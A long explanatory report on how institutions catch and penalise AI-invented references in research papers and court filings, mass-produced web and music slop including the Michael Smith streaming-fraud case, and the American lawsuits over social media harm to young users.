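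The Next Web (2026) reports that a moderator must find the evidence, a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. The rule does not penalize anyone who uses a chatbot and checks the result, so arXiv does not have to prove who wrote a paragraph. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that software flags suspect papers and readers can report those it misses. All co-authors usually share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands of physicists over one member's submission. In some cases, the peer-review requirement lapses after about three accepted papers.

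Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomed the ban because science has many rules and few means of enforcing them. Reese Richardson, who led the study of organised fraud discussed earlier, doubts that arXiv can apply the ban widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that staff would have to judge thousands of manuscripts a year and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, other authors have little reason to change.

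Zhao's figures support his estimate of the workload. An increase of 3.6 percentage points in papers with a few unmatched references means roughly 1,000 more such papers a month at arXiv's volume in spring 2026. ArXiv's nearly 300 volunteer moderators already handle about 1,000 papers a day.

It is unclear how many authors arXiv has banned. Sigurðsson gave no number in July. In October, the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), summarising a report in *Nature*, said that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May, but this may be a loose description of the new policy.

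Submissions to arXiv have kept rising. It received 40,363 in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and Gault (2026) reports that it then limited each author to two a month. In October it still received 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The ban targets unchecked output, not the number of papers, so this rise doesn't prove that it has failed. Zhao's data end nine months before the ban, so they cannot show whether authors have become more careful.

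Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, objects that a banned researcher will post elsewhere. Dietterich replies that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host the work, and that platforms need to cooperate.

### Screening before publication

Checking references at submission avoids most of the argument about penalties, because there is no published paper to retract. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, tried this with software from the company GPTZero. The software checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to review. About 1,000 manuscripts contained a flagged citation. The organisers rejected the manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but would not disclose how many.

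Journals have also started checking references. IOP Publishing now runs Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns. Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some prove harmless. In January 2026, Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions over fake references, which she found with plagiarism software and her own searches. She also bars the authors from resubmitting the work. Taylor & Francis and Sage are more lenient and may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions.

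People still need to check what these tools flag. *Nature* checked by hand the 100 publications that the software had ranked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000, and 22 were false alarms. Journals format references differently, and databases miss some real works. An editor who automatically rejected every flagged manuscript would punish some authors for citing an obscure journal. Still, a person can settle most of these cases with a few searches, which is far less work than investigating a suspicious blot.

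### Do newer models invent fewer references?

Tools that retrieve papers before writing about them invent far fewer references than a chatbot working from its training alone. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and concluded that such tools almost never invent one. They search an index of real papers and use ordinary code, rather than the language model, to verify each citation.

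That improvement is not yet visible in the literature. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of levelling off in 2025, even though models with better reasoning and search had become available, and the most recent rate Topaz found is also his highest. Neither audit fairly tests the models of 2026, because a paper published in January 2026 may have been written many months earlier with an older model. The total also depends on how many people use the tools. If a new model produces half as many invented references but three times as many authors paste its output into their papers, the number of invented references rises by 50%.

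Better retrieval may still leave real papers cited for claims they do not make, an error that is harder to find than an invented reference. Hosseini considers inaccurate and biased citations a bigger problem than invented ones, and says researchers are far from even being able to detect them. A database can confirm that the cited paper exists, but somebody still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

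## Invented precedents in court filings

Chatbots invent court cases for the same reason they invent research papers, but a fake case has to get past an opposing lawyer who is paid to find fault with it.

A precedent is an earlier court decision that judges follow, or at least weigh, when the same legal question comes up again. Trial judges generally have to follow the appeals court above them, so one well-chosen case can win an argument. American lawyers identify each case by a citation such as 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Anyone with a legal database can look it up.

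Lawyers and judges have more at stake in checking citations than most readers of a scientific paper. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, whoever signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the precedents, since a case may say less than the other side claims, or a higher court may have overturned it. The judge has to look them up too, because an appeals court can throw out a ruling based on bad law.

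### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a serving cart that he said had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing it. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which made up some cases.

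Judge P. Kevin Castel described what followed in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). On 1 March Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief without reading any of the cases in it. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them, and listed seven. Castel also searched without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got another week by falsely claiming to be on vacation. On 25 April he filed what he presented as excerpts, several of which ChatGPT had also written. One of these, *Varghese*, began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a complaint from a man who had missed an overbooked flight. An unrelated case appears at its cited location, page 1339 of volume 925.

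Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had threatened penalties. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also made them write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

The detection lag was 14 days and the sanction lag 99 days. By comparison, journals take an estimated median of 38 months to decide what to do about a suspect clinical paper. The sanction lag could have been shorter, because 71 of the 99 days passed before anyone admitted the truth. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had done so soon after Avianca's reply.

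The case became famous around the world. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" a lot of lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in Willison (2025), *AI Hallucination Cases*, he called that guess naive.

### How many cases there have been

Willison was writing about *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin had started in April 2025. It lists court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It held 116 cases in May 2025 and 719 by mid-December, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

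Most of these cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October and found 885 from self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. In July 2025 Charlotin told the American radio network NPR that he suspected there were many more, in a story that MPR News (2025) also carried. Some entries record only a warning rather than a punishment.

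The number of cases has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools.

Part of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Robert's figures imply that 2,217 of the cases date from before October. The whole database had only 2,184 on 10 October, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older decisions in the following six weeks. The same figures imply that the database now has 944 cases from before 2026, compared with the 719 it had in mid-December 2025. Britain shows no fall so far. The barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected British cases on 3 September in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), and 100 on 28 October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations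 Tracker* (2026). The rapid growth seems to be over, at least in the United States, but it is too early to be confident of a lasting decline.

### From a reminder to a six-month suspension

Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Another way to see the range is to compare some of the best-known orders, all of which Vaquill describes:

| Case | Penalty | The lawyers' response |
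|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | $5,000 | Stood by the fake cases for over two months |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest so far | Deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming when questioned |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI |

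The *Couvrette* judge called the partial correction a cover-up. In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the courts wrote that more candour would or might have brought a lighter penalty. Judges seem to punish dishonesty about the mistake at least as much as the mistake itself.

The largest penalties have grown. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, put the highest American penalty up to October 2025 at $31,100. These totals can include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Some lawyers have also lost their cases. In October 2026 a New York federal judge who had already imposed "case-terminating sanctions" ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his fake citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In June a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI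 to argue it, as Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*.

But a lawyer in another court may face almost no punishment. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that merely reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", over the objection of a judge who wanted a penalty. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) mentions a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, yet still granted part of what he had asked for. Granting it makes sense, because a client with a good case should not lose it over a lawyer's carelessness, but it also makes the penalty less frightening.

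### When the judge misses it

In a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted the court's order, a common practice where judges are overworked. The judge signed the order, which relied on apparently fake cases, and an appeals court later vacated it. According to *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, the signed order was apparently the first known ruling in favour of someone relying on such citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of AI and missing legal authority, notes that judges' own orders are now among the documented cases.

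The Georgia order shows how the incentives described above can fail. They work well when both sides have competent lawyers and the judge has time. Busy local courts may have neither, and an invented precedent is most likely to decide a case unnoticed there.

Exposing a fake doesn't erase it either, because a judge who penalises someone for citing an invented case usually prints its name and citation, which then appear in legal databases inside a genuine ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases, flag these citations. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in the first version of their brief, though they soon caught the error.

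### Why punishment has not stopped it

Punishing offenders reduces offences only if it changes what other people do. A federal judge in Indiana wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

More people are using AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain the fifteenfold rise in American decisions involving lawyers between 2024 and 2025, though use among older lawyers may have grown faster.

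Better detection probably accounts for some of the rise, but not most of it. Courts and opposing lawyers have become more alert, and some judges now criticise lawyers who fail to notice the other side's fakes, according to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier (2026). Charlotin began collecting cases only in April 2025, so he may have missed more of the earlier ones. But opposing lawyers had the same reasons to look up precedents in 2024, and a citation to a nonexistent case is hard to overlook.

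Nobody knows how likely a lawyer is to be caught citing an invented case. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells legal software, counts about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million American lawsuits since January 2023, or one in 42,000. That ratio greatly understates the risk, because most of those lawsuits probably never involved a brief written with AI. About 27% of the American decisions involving lawyers record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. If one fake citation in ten led to a court decision, the expected cost would be roughly 0.1 × 0.27 × $3,000, or $81, which is less than many lawyers charge for half an hour. The damage to a lawyer's reputation is presumably a much stronger deterrent than the money.

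That calculation assumes that the lawyer knows the risk and weighs it, and many apparently don't. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". That excuse has become less believable since 2023, but knowing about the problem does not seem to be enough. In January 2026, the defendants in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The lawyer responsible chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York lawyer who filed more fake cases after the other side had exposed six in his opening brief. Some of the new ones were in the reply that admitted "a serious error".

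Better models may even make people less careful. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that had been free to the public between 2023 and 2025. About 25% of citations were fake for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best version from mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer versions also put more citations in each document. If errors occur independently, a lawyer who checks four citations at random has a 68% chance of finding a fake at the 25% rate. At 1.23%, the chance is only 5%, even though a brief with twenty citations would still contain at least one fake 22% of the time. The experiment did not include any model from 2026, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that recent tools are better.

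Self-represented people are probably the biggest obstacle to deterrence, since they account for 59% of the American entries. They have no licence to lose, though a court can dismiss their case or make them pay the other side's costs, as one in Maine did eight days before the *Mata* fine. Many go to court only once, so they are unlikely to have read about anyone else's punishment. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison, is not surprised that they rely on cheap AI tools in a country where most people cannot afford a lawyer.

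### New rules and better checks

In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered that filings in his court be either free of AI or checked by a human against traditional sources, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lawyers embrace AI tools amid lack of uniform rules in courts*. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association told law firm managers to set clear AI policies. Florida has since changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their legal authorities exist, and Texas has proposed something similar. Other courts doubt that such rules are needed, and the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered one but decided against it. Rule 11 already covers fake cases, so a new certification requirement mostly serves as a reminder.

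There is little sign that the reminders work. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Charlotin credits the technology for the falling numbers in 2026, though penalties could also explain them. If fear of punishment is responsible, cases involving lawyers should fall faster over the next year than those involving self-represented people.

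Checking citations automatically looks more promising. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free tool that looks up a citation, and a version for developers that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million known citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. Their test system, which used GPT-5 with access to legal databases, caught every non-existent case. Its overall recall of 84.4% and F1 of 55.0% imply that only about 41% of its alerts were correct, so a clerk would still have to review them.

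Such screening would be less effective against subtler errors. The appeals court that declined to adopt an AI rule observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Somebody has to read the decision to catch these, and many American decisions are available only by paid subscription. In Canada, a free database covers most court opinions, so judges can reasonably expect even people without lawyers to check that a case exists.

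## Mass-produced web pages, videos and songs

Most mass-produced web pages, videos and songs, however poor, break no law and may contain no false statement. A judge can fine a lawyer for citing an invented precedent, but the penalty for mass-produced content usually comes from a private company, which can rank it lower in its search results, stop paying for it or delete it.

### Content farms

People mass-produced web pages long before AI could write them. In the late 2000s, critics used the term "content farm" for companies that paid freelancers small sums to write thousands of articles on whatever people were searching for. The best known was Demand Media, which started in 2006 and owned the how-to site eHow.

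Demand Media's software chose the subjects. It searched nearly a terabyte of data on searches, web traffic and keyword rates (what advertisers pay to appear next to particular search terms), according to a *Wired* article quoted by Discover. If many people wanted to know how to repair a burnt carpet, and advertisers would pay well to reach them, the company ordered an article about it. Steven Kydd, who ran production, wrote in a column quoted by MediaShift (2010) that such algorithms could predict an article's audience and advertisers before anyone wrote it.

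More than 10,000 freelancers turned out about 4,000 articles and videos a day, according to Poynter, for $15 an article and $20 a video. A reporter who tried the work for Time's *Working for the Web's Big Content Machine* earned $15 for tips on recovering data from a hard disc and $7.50 for finding out whether giraffes are sacred. Poynter put the company's expected revenue for the year at $200 million, of which $17 million, or 8.5%, went to the people making the content. (Demand Media also sold web addresses, so not all of the revenue came from articles.)

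Richard MacManus of the technology site ReadWriteWeb published an analysis of the company in August 2009. On 13 December, he followed it with a post warning that the media, blogs and Google should be worried about content farms (Poynter, 2010). On 24 February 2011, Google announced a change to its rankings that became known as Panda. The change demoted sites that added little value or copied from others, and it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). In April, Google (2011) extended the change to all English-language users and began giving some weight to which sites people had blocked. The new signals affected about another 2% of American queries.

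The sanction came a little over fourteen months after the December post. Detection had taken about three years, counting from the company's start date.

The 11.8% is the share of searches whose results changed, which is a poor measure of how much junk was left. The effect on Demand Media was also milder than Panda's reputation suggests. Visits to eHow from search engines fell by roughly 20% after the February and April changes, and total page views by 12%, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Adweek's *Google Behind Sudden Demand Media Pay Boost*. The company began offering some feature writers up to $350 a story. Demand Media's decline took years, although Fortune (2011) called Panda the company's moment of reckoning. Demand Media had once been worth more than $2 billion, and ArnoldIT's *Demand Media and the Decline of the Content Farm* (2013) put its value in December 2013 at about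 a quarter of the peak. Because the fall was so slow, Panda probably wasn't the only cause.

A lower rank in Google's search results is more likely to make an article unprofitable if it was expensive to produce. Suppose an article costs $15 and would have earned $30 from advertising. It still makes a profit if the lower rank reduces its visitors by 20%, and it loses money only if they fall by more than half. If a language model writes the article for one cent, visitors have to fall by more than 99.9% before it loses money.

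### How slop makes money

Slop is low-quality content made in bulk with generative AI, usually for advertising or royalty income. The owner of a slop website sells advertising space, as Demand Media did, and needs visitors from search engines or social media. YouTube channels that qualify for payment receive a share of the revenue from advertisements shown with their videos, so a channel can make money from thousands of dull videos even if each gets few views.

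In March 2024 Google banned what it called scaled content abuse, which means making large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. The rule applies whether people or software write the pages, so Google doesn't have to prove that a text came from a chatbot. The company expected this and related changes to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and in April it put the reduction at 45%. Google measured this reduction itself, and outsiders see too few searches to check it.

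YouTube made a similar change in July 2025, when it renamed its rule against repetitious content and made clear that "inauthentic content" included mass-produced videos. A channel that breaks the rule can lose its share of advertising revenue, but its videos can stay online. YouTube Music had also introduced labels for AI music by October 2026, according to *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026).

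Music streaming services pay differently, which makes fake listeners profitable. A service generally puts a set percentage of its revenue into a royalty pool and divides the pool by each artist's share of the streams. Suppose one month's pool is $1 million and real listeners play songs 200 million times. A fraudster who adds 2 million fake plays collects 2/202 of the pool, or about $9,900. This money comes out of other artists' royalties, because the service pays out $1 million either way.

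### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. Most of the details come from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith bought e-mail addresses in bulk and used them to open accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. At times he had as many as 10,000 accounts. He paid people to type in invented names for them, and he usually chose family plans because they cost less per user. Programs on rented cloud computers made the accounts play his songs continuously.

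On 20 October 2017 he e-mailed himself an estimate of what his bots (automated listeners) could earn. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots on each, or 1,040 in all. Each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent per stream, they would bring in $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

He didn't have enough songs. If he had spread those streams over 100 songs, each would have had about 6,600 plays a day, which looks suspicious for an unknown musician, but with 10,000 songs each would have had only 66. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. He had tried using a music publicist's catalogue and selling fake streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs.

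In October 2018 Smith started streaming songs from an AI music company, whose chief executive was soon sending him thousands a week. Under a contract signed in February 2019, he paid the company $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The chief executive described the product to him as "instant music" rather than music. Smith gave the files random titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000 a month. In a single month of 2023 his bots produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

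Several companies noticed something wrong along the way:

| Date | Warning or penalty | Smith's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor told him one song showed signs of fake streaming | Denied any intention of fraud |
| October 2018 | The same distributor planned to withdraw all his releases | Denied fraud and asked how to appeal |
| March 2019 | A streaming platform concluded that he had committed fraud | Denied it and demanded his music back |
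| March–April 2023 | The collective that pays songwriters' digital royalties halted his payments | Representatives denied that he used bots or AI |
| September 2024 | Prosecutors charged him | Pleaded guilty in March 2026 |

The first warning came only a year after the scheme began, but it and the next three were private. Smith used several distributors and platforms, so he could lose one and still collect from the others. The collective decided to stop paying five years after the first warning, and the charges came another eighteen months later, as Fortune (2024) reported on 5 September.

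Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*), less than the $10 million or more in the indictment. On 6 October 2026, more than eight and a half years after the distributor's first warning, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026).

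Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Smith's lawyers argued against prison because the scheme had hardly affected any artist and the publicity would deter others. The first argument is half right, since each artist lost very little, but the money still had to come from somebody.

Cooke describes Smith's conviction as the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States, although Denmark had already convicted one. It's a limited precedent for dealing with slop, because Smith's crime was inventing listeners and lying about them. Uploading hundreds of thousands of AI songs and waiting for real people to play them would not have been wire fraud. AI made the fraud much easier to hide, but Smith had already been running bots for about a year before he used any AI music.

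### What Spotify and Deezer have counted

According to River's *Spotify Removes Over 50 Million AI 'Slop and Spam' Tracks* (2026), Spotify announced new protections against AI abuses in September 2025. In the summer of 2026, it announced "AI Persona" badges for AI-generated artists and a plan to keep their music out of recommended playlists (Stereogum, *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"*, 2026).

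In October 2026, Spotify reported that it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from its recommendations and removed more than 75 million from the service, two totals that headlines have tended to confuse. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that the 50 million may still be available to anyone who searches for them, and that Spotify gave no period for the 75 million. In July, a Spotify director had said that 75 million tracks were removed in 2025 alone, according to TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026). If that is right, the October total either leaves out 2026 or has not been updated. It is also unclear how many of the tracks involved AI, since TechSpot calls them all AI-generated and McNeal calls them spam.

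The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to its press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Between January 2025 and August 2026 it detected 42 million such tracks and excluded them from recommendations. They account for 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025. On these figures, genuine listening to AI songs could be as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Deezer withholds royalties for the streams it identifies as fraudulent.

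These numbers aren't quite consistent either. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks during 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. That leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the 90,000 that arrive daily. Perhaps Deezer also found older tracks, or counted differently in the two years. PCWPlus reported in July that Deezer would start deleting AI tracks that fraudsters had boosted or that nobody had played for six months, but the October press release still lists removal among "potential future actions".

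One of the few figures on how much AI music remains on other services comes from a competitor, Deezer, which examined the music libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of them already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in a high number, and a single track in a large library is enough for a person to be counted. Still, the finding suggests that a good deal of AI music gets past the other services' filters, or that they choose to allow it.

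Listeners are unlikely to catch AI-generated songs, whereas readers of a scientific paper can at least compare two blots to look for signs of forgery. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. In the 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music.

### Acting late and acting overnight

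The companies that can stop mass-produced content often make money from it. Google needed good search results to keep its users, but it also earned money from advertising on content farms. Poynter described Demand Media as the top producer of videos for YouTube, which Google owns. Streaming services have even less reason to act quickly, because the royalty pool is a share of revenue, so fake streams take money from musicians and cost the service little. Smith even used more than $1.3 million of his royalties, loaded onto debit cards, to buy subscriptions for his bots. Spotify has also been expanding its own AI products during the clean-up, according to ROMBO Magazine's *Spotify Cut 50 Million AI Tracks From Recommendations* (2026).

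So a platform can tolerate junk for years without much visible harm to its finances. This doesn't prove that the companies delayed on purpose. Record labels and musicians lose money to fraud and can press the services to act, and a reliable detector takes time to build.

Platforms can act very quickly once they decide to. Google announced Panda, a change to its search ranking formula, within about a day of introducing it, and by then it had already changed the results of more than a tenth of searches. Journals usually investigate papers one at a time, but Google could demote sites by changing the formula, without showing that anyone had lied or contacting the sites.

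The same shortcut makes mistakes harder to correct. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Google Panda* reports that soon after Panda's launch, website owners filled Google's forum with complaints that copied pages were outranking the originals, and Google asked for examples to help it find the copies. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* reports that some smaller sites with a lot of advertising also lost visibility. Google published general advice on judging a site's quality, which helps publishers, but much less than a retraction notice helps an author. A publisher whose traffic has fallen may not know whether Google has penalised the site or found better ones.

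On a music streaming service, even a low error rate can affect many songs. If a service received 90,000 songs by human musicians a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would label 900 of those songs a day as AI-generated, or more than 300,000 a year. The harm to each musician may be modest if the song is only labeled or left out of recommendations, but automatic deletion would be much harsher.

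Appeals help only if the service can tell honest musicians from dishonest ones. When the streaming platform took down Smith's music in 2019, he complained that it had given him no proof and no chance to defend himself, and said he had only hired promotion companies that claimed to be legitimate. He was lying, but a musician whose promoter had secretly bought fake streams could truthfully have made much the same complaint.

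## Harm to young users of social media: the American lawsuits

Google, YouTube and Spotify can decide what to do about junk that other people upload, but when the complaint is about how a platform itself works, somebody outside the company usually has to act. In the United States, juries, judges and state attorneys general acted in 2026, about fifteen years after doctors first warned that social media might be making teenagers depressed. Even the correction of Yoshitaka Fujii's fraudulent trials was faster, with twelve years between the first criticism and a recommendation for retraction.

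### From launch to lawsuit

Facebook started in February 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Instagram in October 2010. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006 and bought Instagram in 2012. Its parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021.

In March 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a clinical report, *The Impact of Social Media on Children, Adolescents, and Families*. It tentatively warned doctors about "Facebook depression", a condition that researchers had proposed in teenagers who spent a great deal of time on social media.

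By 2018, some Meta staff were more definite. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, recounts witnesses' descriptions of an internal report from that year that called several features "addictive-like", including autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and endless scrolling, which keeps loading posts so the page never ends.

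The public learned of Facebook's research in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. One slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. The survey recorded what teenagers believed, so it couldn't show how Instagram had affected them. But the leak showed that the company had collected evidence of possible harm without publishing it.

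Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation that began that year, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). On 24 October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court, and others sued in their own courts. They alleged that Meta had designed its platforms to drive excessive use, lied about their safety and illegally collected data on children under 13. New Mexico sued separately that December.

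The sanction lag ended with a New Mexico jury's verdict in March 2026. It lasted fifteen years if the 2011 report counts as the first public warning, or four and a half years if the count starts from the leak.

### How the plaintiffs got round Section 230

The main legal obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a platform as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts there. If a man falsely accuses his neighbour of theft on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but generally not Facebook. The neighbour could, however, sue a newspaper that printed the same accusation as a letter.

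The protection applies when the defendant runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the material came from someone else. A parent who sues because Instagram showed her daughter posts about extreme dieting may well lose for this reason. The plaintiffs therefore argued that Meta, like any other manufacturer, had a duty to make a reasonably safe product and had breached that duty through its own design choices. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher.

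Courts had been moving in this direction for several years. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court allowed claims over the death of a ten-year-old girl after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. The court reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, even though a user had made the video. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about design, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

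Design and content are harder to separate than the plaintiffs suggest. Endless scrolling would hardly keep anyone on an app if the posts were dull, so some of the harm must come from the posts. The New Mexico judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from a claim about its design, but he declined to order changes to endless scrolling or autoplay. Because those features directly affect how content appears, he thought such an order might violate Section 230 or the constitutional right to free speech. He also thought it could damage Meta unreasonably if its competitors kept the same features.

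### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

Thousands of families, school districts and local governments have sued social media companies. Courts choose a few of these suits as test cases, or bellwethers, to show both sides how juries react. Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian, was the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial. She testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, two years below Meta's minimum age, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

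Her lawyers compared endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters to a "digital casino". They showed jurors an internal Meta document that read "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* reports that TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her in January on undisclosed terms.

Meta and Google argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They pointed to signs in Kaley's medical records that she had suffered emotional and physical abuse at home, and said her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Google also argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media.

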